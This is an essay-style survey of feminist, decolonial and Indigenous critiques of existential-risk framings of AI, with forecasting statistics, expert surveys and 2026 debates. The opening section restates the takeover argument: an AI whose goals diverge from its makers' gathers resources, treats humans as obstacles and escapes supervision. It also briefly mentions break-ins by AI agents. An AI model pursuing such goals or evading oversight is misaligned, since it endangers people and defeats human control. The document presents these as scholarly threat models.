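# Feminist and decolonial critiques of existential-risk framings of AI

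## What the critics object to

People who frame AI as an existential risk consider human extinction one of its gravest dangers and want governments to prioritise it. Feminist, decolonial, Black and Indigenous scholars object to this priority, arguing that it reflects the outlook of a narrow group, mostly Western, male and wealthy, and sidelines the harm AI already does to people with less power. An existential risk is usually defined, following the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, as a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide loss that humanity as a whole could survive. Present harms are those that AI systems and their production already cause, such as discrimination, abuse, exploitative labour and surveillance.

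### The warning, and two research fields

The people who issue the warning argue that companies are trying to build systems that exceed human reasoning in most fields, and that such a system might improve itself faster than anyone could supervise it. Its goals could diverge from those its makers intended. Whatever its goals, it could reach them more easily with more resources and fewer obstacles, and in New Humanist's summary of the argument, humans could be both. They argue that greater intelligence would not make the system care about people, since a machine can be brilliant at solving problems and indifferent to pain. In Bostrom's deliberately absurd illustration, retold by a columnist in The Irish Times, a superintelligent system assigned to make paper clips converts all available matter, including people, into paper clips. After an ordinary engineering failure, someone is left to correct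 it, but this failure might leave no one. The best-known form of the warning is a one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023, whose signatories called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI two months after an open letter had called for a pause in AI development. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The press release also called it crucial to address the negative effects that people around the world already feel, which the statement itself did not mention. According to a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives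 warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was brief because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Critics thought that these risks were getting plenty of attention. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that Bryson, one of the critics, called the statement "openly regulatory interference".

Much of the dispute is between two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety is a research and advocacy field that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. AI ethics is concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI in use. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, was an early funder of AI safety. Some of its members are longtermists, who believe that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists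 give extinction special weight because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. But people who expect AI to kill everyone now alive have enough reason to worry without accepting longtermism.

Researchers disagree about what AI safety covers. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) defines it to include the ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms of the most advanced systems as well as existential ones. A narrower definition covers only weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control. Whether a chatbot's racism counts as a safety problem depends on which definition a laboratory or government adopts, and several of the critics' complaints are essentially objections to the narrower one.

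### The traditions behind the critique

Feminist science studies examines how researchers' social position affects what they find out. Its best-known thesis, standpoint theory, holds that knowledge depends on social position and that marginalized positions can yield insight others miss. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) explains that people achieve a standpoint by inquiring together into their situation, not just by belonging to a group. The American theorist Donna Haraway contributed the related idea of situated knowledge, which is presented as coming from a particular place and body rather than from nowhere. These ideas give critics an obvious objection to percentage estimates of the chance of human extinction that are given without any account of who is estimating.

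Decolonial theory uses the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's concept of coloniality, the patterns of power, labour and knowledge that began under colonial rule and outlast it. *AI Empire*, a 2023 paper by Jasmina Tacheva and Srividya Ramasubramanian, applies the concept to generative AI and traces the industry's global order to coloniality, racial capitalism and patriarchy. On this account, underpaying workers in formerly colonized countries to label training data continues a colonial pattern of labour, and a regulator who attends only to what future machines might do will leave that pattern in place.

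Sylvia Wynter, the Jamaican writer and philosopher, is the central figure in Black studies for this debate. She argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as the standard for being human and defines everyone else by their distance from him. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro apply this argument to AI safety. They argue that whoever defines the field decides whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias.

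Indigenous scholars write from the history of peoples whose societies colonizers destroyed, so for them the end of a world can be something that has already happened. This history shapes their priorities. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), which cites *AI Empire*, asks what technology researchers can do about an existing danger to life, the crisis of missing and murdered Indigenous relatives.

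The most prominent critic, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, draws on several of these traditions. She left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

### Eight claims in one critique

The critique contains at least eight claims, which critics usually present together in a single essay or interview. Some of these claims could be true and others false, and they need different evidence.

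Critics say the forecasters are too alike. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a research community dominated by White and Asian, English-speaking men. A headcount could check that description, but not whether a more varied group would forecast differently. To show that, critics need a philosophical argument that social position affects judgments about future machines as well as judgments about oppression. The complaint also appears in work that takes catastrophic risk seriously, since the same paper warns that policymakers who wait for hard evidence could face AI's equivalent of Chernobyl.

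A deeper version of the objection concerns the word "humanity", which on Wynter's account has long meant only some people. Critics support this conceptual claim by reading definitions and documents closely. Silva points out that most safety frameworks published by leading AI companies set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but not for racial discrimination; Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Silva also used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Some of that gap comes from the method, which assigned each paper to only one field and listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias would rarely be classed as safety. A more reliable figure is that only 3 of the 254 papers on race, across all fields, described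 racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Researchers plainly keep the two subjects apart, but counting abstracts cannot establish whether they do so because they value some lives less.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also argue that the ideas behind both the pursuit of general AI and the fear of it descend from eugenics, through seven ideologies for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. At a public event, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said that eugenics had been her main interest in the subject from the start. They support the argument by tracing who read, taught and paid whom. Disreputable origins do not make a forecast false, so they also have to show that the present argument still relies partly on the old assumptions.

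Critics also read race and gender in stories about artificial workers who revolt. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), as Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts, the robots, named from the Czech for indentured labour, rise and exterminate their masters. Close reading can show what a story encodes, but linking the play to what a computer scientist fears today requires evidence from outside the play.

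Surveys can also show whether worry about existential risk from AI belongs mainly to an elite, if they break down opinion by income, sex, race and country. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes a similar-sounding objection that no poll would refute, because it concerns whose danger prompts action, not who is afraid. In a passage that Belshaw reproduces in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she objects to waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world, because the delay implies that threats to everyone else did not matter until then.

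The critics' claim that newspapers report most often is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy specialist at University College London quoted in Prospect, warns that regulators who plan for "a future fantasy" give up on governing the technology they have. Supporters of the hypothesis tend to argue from the gravity of the neglected harms, but showing that existential-risk talk causes the neglect requires some idea of where the attention would otherwise have gone. Silva found that safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers and overtook ethics, but this does not establish distraction either, since one field can outgrow another without taking anything from it. Experiments on readers and records of budgets and legislation come closer to testing the causal claim.

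Some critics add that the poor and the formerly colonized countries would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who studies technology and global development, described a plausible catastrophe in WEMU's *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity* (2026), in which an attack leaves a city without power for a week, patients on medical devices die, and water and sanitation collapse. No AI disaster of that size has happened, so the evidence has to come from earlier disasters of other kinds. The claim of unequal harm is hard to reconcile with the charge that existential risk is a distraction, because people who would suffer first have a strong interest in prevention. It also applies to global catastrophe but hardly at all to extinction, which would leave nobody better off than anyone else.

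Finally, critics object that companies profit from the fear of extinction. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the supreme importance of their own work. The columnist in The Irish Times adds that a product powerful enough to destroy the world sounds like one powerful enough to enrich its investors. Company accounts, share prices and lobbying records can show who gained, but they are poor evidence of motive, since a firm can make money from a fear its staff sincerely hold.

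### The dispute in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from vast quantities of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation from Anthropic on X and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He also conceded that the company had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human purposes. Both men said that current models pose no threat of extinction, although Coxon described that summer's break-ins by AI agents as warning shots.

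Coxon insisted that the post was no marketing stunt. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that he raised the possibility of a temporary pause on improving models. He is therefore unlikely to have been making a sales pitch, but the companies may still gain from such warnings. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) notes that investors pushed Anthropic's shares 17% above the offer price when trading began on 19 November. The warnings had evidently not scared buyers off, but it is impossible to tell from the price whether they had attracted any.

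Critics renewed the charge of diversion within days. Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of the industry's claims, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) on 10 September that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies had made AI's real harms worse, though he granted that Coxon had shed useful light on how people inside the companies think. His objection needs no feminist or decolonial premise. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect, addressed who gets a hearing, complaining of "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and calling for many more kinds of expertise. Gebru, who had just won a Right Livelihood Award, said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) at the start of October that the claims of existential risk were overblown. Gebru saw regulatory capture instead, with company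 heads marketing their systems as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves.

The most explicitly feminist restatement came from South Africa on 1 November. In Daily Maverick's *Forget future existential threats* (2026), Janine Deselaers and Janet Heard of Stellenbosch University responded to the new calls for a pause by describing how AI makes it easier to harass women. They cite an Oxford Internet Institute study that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes; 96% of those analysed targeted identifiable women. They argue that slowing AI down in the abstract would not help while platforms still earn money from misogyny, and they ask why the women affected must keep waiting. Gebru returned to the theme in a CNN interview, summarized in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, and added that geopolitical rivalry, like hypothetical machines,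 draws attention away from discrimination and concentrated power.

Opinion has not divided neatly by background. Aakash Singh Rathore, who argues from Buddhist and Gandhian thought, fears that a superintelligent machine would become morally unintelligible to us (*Aakash Singh Rathore*, Hindustan Times). Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* derides the trading of extinction odds as a Silicon Valley habit, but cautions left-leaning critics against dismissing the fear by reflex. Toyama, who has taught in Ghana and co-founded Microsoft's research laboratory in India, grades disasters by the number of zeros in the count of people affected. He doubts that AI could easily kill every human being, but guesses that a disaster harming tens or hundreds of thousands is already possible and that one harming billions could be months or years away.

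## Does it matter who makes the forecasts?

Toyama's guesses and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% are personal judgments, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate from. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told BBC Newsnight in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, then added that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable. When a forecast is mostly judgment, it is reasonable to ask who is making it. Feminist philosophers of science have worked on that question since the 1980s, and their answers are more cautious than their reputation suggests.

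### What standpoint theory claims

The political theorist Nancy Hartsock set out the idea in *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983). Marx had argued that workers could come to understand capitalism better than owners, whose position distorted their view of it. Hartsock made a similar argument about women, who did most of the work of feeding, cleaning and raising children. She argued that people who do this work can learn, through analysis and political struggle, things about how a society runs that people who only benefit from the work are free to ignore.

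In *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described how such insight might arise. Black domestic workers in the United States knew white families intimately but never belonged to them, so they could see where the families' picture of themselves was wrong. Collins thought Black women in sociology were in a similar position because they had learned the discipline's assumptions and could notice where these didn't fit their own lives.

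In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Haraway called the view from nowhere a "god trick", but she also warned against romanticising the oppressed, who in her view can be mistaken like anyone else. The philosopher Sandra Harding argued that peer review and replication catch errors that scientists disagree about, but miss any assumption that the whole community shares. Her remedy, "strong objectivity", requires researchers to examine their own social position as critically as their subject, and to start their questions from the lives of marginalised people.

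In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), Alison Wylie, a philosopher of archaeology, defended standpoint theory by arguing that on some questions people with less power have evidence, or skill in interpreting it, that others lack. We have to find out case by case which questions these are. She rejected the idea that all women, or all members of any group, share an essential outlook, and the idea that oppressed people automatically know better. Opponents had attributed both ideas to the theory.

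Critics who say that forecasts depend on who makes them can mean different things. The modest thesis is that all knowledge is situated, which applies to everyone and so gives no group's forecasts an advantage. The stronger thesis, called epistemic advantage, is that marginalized positions sometimes give better access to the truth.

The loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how an advantage of this kind can work. The philosopher Huw Price retells it in a defence of taking AI risk seriously, *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the shuttle's boosters, argued for hours against launching in freezing weather. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed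 put the risk at about 1 in 100. The people with less authority had the better estimate because they worked with the hardware, not because of their low rank.

Nobody has worked with a superintelligent machine, so it is harder to say who has the advantage in forecasting an AI catastrophe. Such a forecast depends on whether companies can build the machine, whether its goals would diverge from theirs, whether they would release it despite warnings, and whether governments would step in. Being harassed with deepfakes teaches a woman little about a future machine's goals, but it may teach her a good deal about how companies treat complaints and how slowly regulators act. Judgments about companies and regulators affect the estimate. In a 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe was to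 kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Someone whom the authorities have ignored for years might trust those rules less and so give a higher estimate. Standpoint theory therefore gives no reason to expect a more representative panel to worry less.

### A critique from inside the field

The fullest case for a wider range of forecasters came from Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford and Luke Kemp at Cambridge, both researchers at leading centres for the study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they called the study of global catastrophe vital but judged the field's methods unfit for the purpose. They mainly criticised what they named the techno-utopian approach, which combines longtermism, transhumanism (the view that there is value in moving beyond present human bodies and minds) and total utilitarianism (the view that we should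 maximise the sum of well-being, including that of people who might exist later). They considered this combination rare among the world's population. They conceded that its rarity has no bearing on whether it is true, but objected to relying on it exclusively when so much is uncertain.

Values can enter a probability estimate unnoticed. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Cremer and Kemp point out that journalists repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction, although Ord's category also includes futures in which people survive but humanity loses its potential. Anyone who disagrees with him about what that potential is should give a different number, even if they agree on every fact. Cremer and Kemp also suspect that the field ranks AI above climate change partly because fewer data constrain the stories people can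 tell about AI. When evidence is this scarce, they argue, an estimate will to some degree express the researcher's own preferences, biases and imagination.

In "Democratising Risk", Cremer and Kemp criticise Toby Ord's *The Precipice* for ranking AI as the largest contributor to existential risk, yet recommending research on aligning advanced AI instead of calling for a moratorium or asking citizens what they want. They do not claim that the fear of AI is exaggerated. They expect the public to be more cautious than governments, and want citizens' assemblies to consider any policy that existential-risk researchers propose.

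Cremer and Kemp support their claim that diversity improves judgment by citing a result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a less varied group of individually better ones. This is weaker support than they suggest. In Hong and Page's model, group members take turns improving a solution and can all recognise a better one when it appears, but nobody can yet recognise a better estimate of the chance of extinction. The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* makes a stronger case for recruiting more widely. It argues that the evidence is too sparse to justify relying on a single approach, and that a few funders should not decide which approaches survive.

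Cremer's account of the paper's reception suggests that researchers had reasons to keep quiet. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, she wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish and whether effective altruist funders would turn against them and their institutions. This is only her account, but if critics risk losing that much, agreement among those who stay is weaker evidence that their views are right.

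### A hundred forecasters who count as two

Harding's point about shared assumptions has a counterpart in statistics. People usually trust the average of many forecasts more than a single one because individual errors tend to cancel out, but adding more forecasters does not remove an error they all share.

Suppose that each of n forecasters makes errors with the same variance, σ², and that the errors of any two correlate at r. If r is 0, one person's error reveals nothing about another's; if r is 1, everyone makes the same error. The variance of the panel's average is then

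σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m fully independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 100 forecasters and r = 0.5, m is 100/50.5, or about 2. Recruiting more people like them hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 2.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 10 forecasters count as | 100 count as | 1,000 count as |
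|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If a single forecaster is typically wrong by 20 percentage points, the average of 100 independent forecasters will typically be wrong by 2 points. If the correlation between their errors is r = 0.5, the average will typically be wrong by about 14 points. Shared errors also make forecasters agree more closely, so the panel looks more certain as r rises. The expected variance within the panel is only σ²(1 − r), where σ² is the variance of each forecaster's error. Researchers can estimate r from questions that have already been settled, but nobody would be alive to score the forecasts if extinction occurred.

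Race and sex are only two of the things that might raise r. Forecasters also read the same papers, work for the same companies and depend on the same funders. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading laboratories. One put the chance of extinction at about 50% and another at no less than 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers admit they recruited through their own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covered people attending a summit. In the discussion under it, one of the organisers conceded that memos circulated for the event had probably influenced some answers, but thought many attendees had replied before reading them. A panel with equal numbers of men and women from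 three laboratories could easily share more errors than an all-male panel drawn from thirty professions.

The calculation shows that a like-minded panel's estimate is less certain than it looks, but not whether it is too high or too low. If 100 forecasters with a large shared error average 10%, the better answer may be 1% or 30%. Adding different people helps only if their errors are in the opposite direction. Suppose the right figure is 10% and two like-minded forecasters both answer 20%. Replacing one of them with someone who answers 2% or someone who answers 40% would make the panel more diverse, but the first change would bring the average to 11% and the second would raise it to 30%.

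### How far the panels disagree

Forecasters' professional background, at least, clearly mattered in a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute. It brought together specialists in catastrophic risk and superforecasters, people who have predicted ordinary events unusually well, and rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces the results for all causes combined, in which the superforecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and of extinction at 1%, while the specialists put them at 20% and 6%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

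The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in forecasts across all the panel's questions comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 70%, experts at 62%, and the general public at 35%.

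AI Impacts, a research group, surveys a broader population: people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Its latest round, published in September 2026, uses answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, they gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median had been 5% a year earlier. The group thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to.

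The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. The same survey's respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Such an effect contributes to r because it pushes everyone who reads the same wording in the same direction. Self-selection can matter even more. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, but also to changed wording and the years between the two surveys.

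These figures don't settle the critics' question about gender and geography. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary separates experts, superforecasters and the public, but gives no breakdown by sex or region, and the AI Impacts figures reported by Portfolio and SMARTmania cover all respondents together. A breakdown would be useful because forecasts differed by region in an earlier round, the 2016 survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74. A panel drawn only from North America would therefore have forecast a later arrival than an international one.

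Agreement between professions is better evidence than agreement within one. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe already matched or exceeded what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Former officials and retired officers learned to think about risk in different settings from machine-learning researchers, so their concern adds more evidence than another hundred researchers' would. However, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, and the survey measured tolerance of risk rather than its probability.

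### Does a suspect origin discredit a forecast?

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. A wealthy man in San Francisco can be right about AI, and pointing out his wealth doesn't answer his argument. But this defence works better for arguments than for bare numbers. If he explains why a machine would resist being switched off, critics have to show what is wrong with his reasoning. If he says only that the chance of extinction is 10%, he is asking others to trust his judgment, so his record, his incentives and how closely he resembles the other forecasters on the panel are relevant evidence. They are reasons to give his estimate less weight, but not to replace it with zero.

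Price argues that critics can dismiss the risk only if its probability is very close to zero, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude ceiling for a risk to the whole species. If the AI researchers' median of 10% were a hundred times too high, the corrected figure of 0.1% would still be ten thousand times Price's ceiling. The comparison is rough, since one figure is per flight and the other covers the whole future of a technology, but no plausible correction for the researchers' like-mindedness would eliminate a difference that large.

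An obvious worry is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. This reply is partly circular as an answer to the critics, because they question that expertise. It still succeeds against outright dismissal, because some of the people who give substantial probabilities are superforecasters and others outside AI safety.

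The principle is less helpful for deciding what to do. Price argues for taking the alarm seriously because a missed catastrophe would do far more harm than a false alarm. Cremer and Kemp show that false alarms can also be harmful. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they later kept, and Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation. It can therefore be reasonable to study a risk on limited evidence but require much stronger evidence before taking drastic measures against it. The principle also does not make present harms less urgent, and Price himself wants researchers to work on both present harms and possible catastrophes.

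Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a forecast alone can't settle that. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a physics paper from 2000, objected that scientists chosen by the managers of experimental facilities were deciding this by personal criteria, which might not represent the public's. The demand for wider representation is most convincing here, because people who would bear a risk have a claim to help set the limit even if they know nothing about the technology.

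### Who has been wrong so far

Insiders' recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress, the opposite of what one would expect if they talked each other into exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the latest.

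A wider panel might not have corrected this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, respondents predicted when AI would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. It is not yet known which forecast is closest, but if AI continues to progress faster than experts predict, the public's will be the least accurate.

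The experts underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance, but they may not have underestimated the risk of extinction, because a more capable machine might still be controllable. However, the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, so anyone who accepts those figures and now expects faster progress should raise their overall estimate.

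Critics make forecasts too, though they rarely attach numbers to them. Gebru calls claims of existential risk overblown, and Marcus writes that AI is not going to kill all humans. Each is judging the future from a particular position. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Forecasts of extinction do badly by that standard. If humanity is still here in 2036, someone who was certain of doom by then will have been wrong, but someone who put the risk at 10% will not have been refuted. Confident reassurance does no better, because each year of survival is equally compatible with a 10% risk that did not materialise.

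Another problem with reassurance is that the argument for it may be flawed, as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) pointed out about calculations of very small risks. The overall probability of disaster is an average of the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed, weighted by the chance of each. Suppose a critic's argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same calculation can also lower very high estimates. Someone whose argument implies a 90% chance of doom, but who gives it only even odds of being sound and would otherwise estimate 2%, should estimate 46%.

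Both camps could forecast events short of extinction, so that their forecasts can later be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about one such event, involving 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The panel thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031, if it happens at all. A critic who considers the experts' 62% absurd could publish a lower figure now and say which failures in the meantime would lead them to raise it.

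## Who counts as "humanity"

A disaster that killed 50 million people would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. The decolonial critique begins with the disasters that this definition excludes.

### How Bostrom sorts disasters

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people are in danger, and by intensity, which is either endurable or terminal. People can recover from or cope with an endurable disaster, while a terminal one kills them or cripples them so badly that they can no longer hope for the kind of life they want. Bostrom's examples fill five of the six resulting categories.

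| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential catastrophe, in the last box, would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom classed a global disaster as endurable if humanity could eventually recover from it, even if it caused enormous suffering. His examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. He added that endurable did not mean acceptable, and that such events might be terminal for persecuted groups. He classed genocide and permanent enslavement as local and terminal, and noted that several American Indian nations had already suffered genocide.

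Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, extended the scheme to future generations, so that an existential risk now had to threaten almost all of them with death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. By "humanity" he meant intelligent life that originates on Earth, whether or not it still belongs to our species. He also described how humanity could survive and still lose its potential. It might never reach "technological maturity", which he defined as economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. Or it might reach that level in a way so flawed that little of the possible value was ever realized and nobody could correct it.

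Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods think this sets the threshold far too high. In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, they point out that no event in recorded history meets it, so no genocide, plague or system of slavery counts as existential. They find this callous and see in it a colonialist attitude that plays down Indigenous suffering. Their main evidence is Bostrom's remark that, for humankind as a whole, the worst disasters of the past are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". They also cite a graph of world population from his 2013 paper, on which he observed that the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register".

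Bostrom ranked genocide below extinction, but he did not treat it as minor. His ranking is compatible with thinking genocide is among the worst things people do. In 2013 he used its wrongness as a premise, arguing that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too. The graph illustrates a narrow point about head counts, that past disasters are a poor guide to how much an extinction would destroy.

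The remark about ripples is harder to defend. Bostrom went on to say that these disasters had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of the species. His list of disasters included smallpox, which Europeans carried to the Americas and which helped them conquer the hemisphere. That conquest surely affected which peoples, languages and institutions shaped the modern world, so someone who cares mainly about the long run has especially good reason not to call it a ripple.

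Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide meets the second half of Bostrom's own definition, because its perpetrators want to eliminate some ways of being human, and doing so permanently narrows what humanity can become. Bostrom could answer that the loss of one people, however terrible, leaves most of humanity's potential intact. This answer works if potential is a quantity of well-being, since other people can make up for the well-being the dead would have had, but nobody can make up the loss if potential includes particular cultures.

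The two sides also read different literatures. Bostrom complained in 2013 that a search of an academic database found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. In Schuster and Woods's view, existential-risk researchers were ignoring this extensive scholarship on the destruction of peoples.

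### Whose world ends

Wynter's *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being* (2003) gave the critics a vocabulary for this complaint. She called the bourgeois standard of humanity "Man" and argued that it "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself", so protecting one group looks like protecting the species. Wynter was not writing about existential risk, but her argument applies readily to the idea of technological maturity. A people who regard land and animals as relatives would be unlikely to choose maximum control over nature as the measure of humanity's progress.

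Wynter contrasted the well-being of Man with that of "the human species itself/ourselves", and she wanted to secure the latter. Her argument therefore gives no reason to stop caring about the species as a whole. A critic who follows her should ask for a truer account of what human beings need, which would have to include survival.

Writing about climate change, the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte objects in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* to stories that place the catastrophe in the future. In *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe*, Whyte (2019) recounts how in the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi people to move about 1,000 miles south, from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains. They had to adjust quickly to a different climate and lost their ties to the plants and animals they had lived with. Whyte argues that for a people in that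 position, losing access to a species is comparable to its extinction. He quotes an estimate that colonisation caused the deaths of 50 million Indigenous people in the Americas, and the organiser Lee Sprague's view that Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have understood as a dystopia.

In Whyte's account, today's Anishinaabe peoples, among them the Potawatomi, would look to their ancestors like societies with "dramatically curtailed collective agency". The phrase closely resembles Bostrom's wording for an existential catastrophe. It suggests that a people can lose its potential while its members and their descendants live on, and that some of those descendants know a good deal about what helps a society through such a loss.

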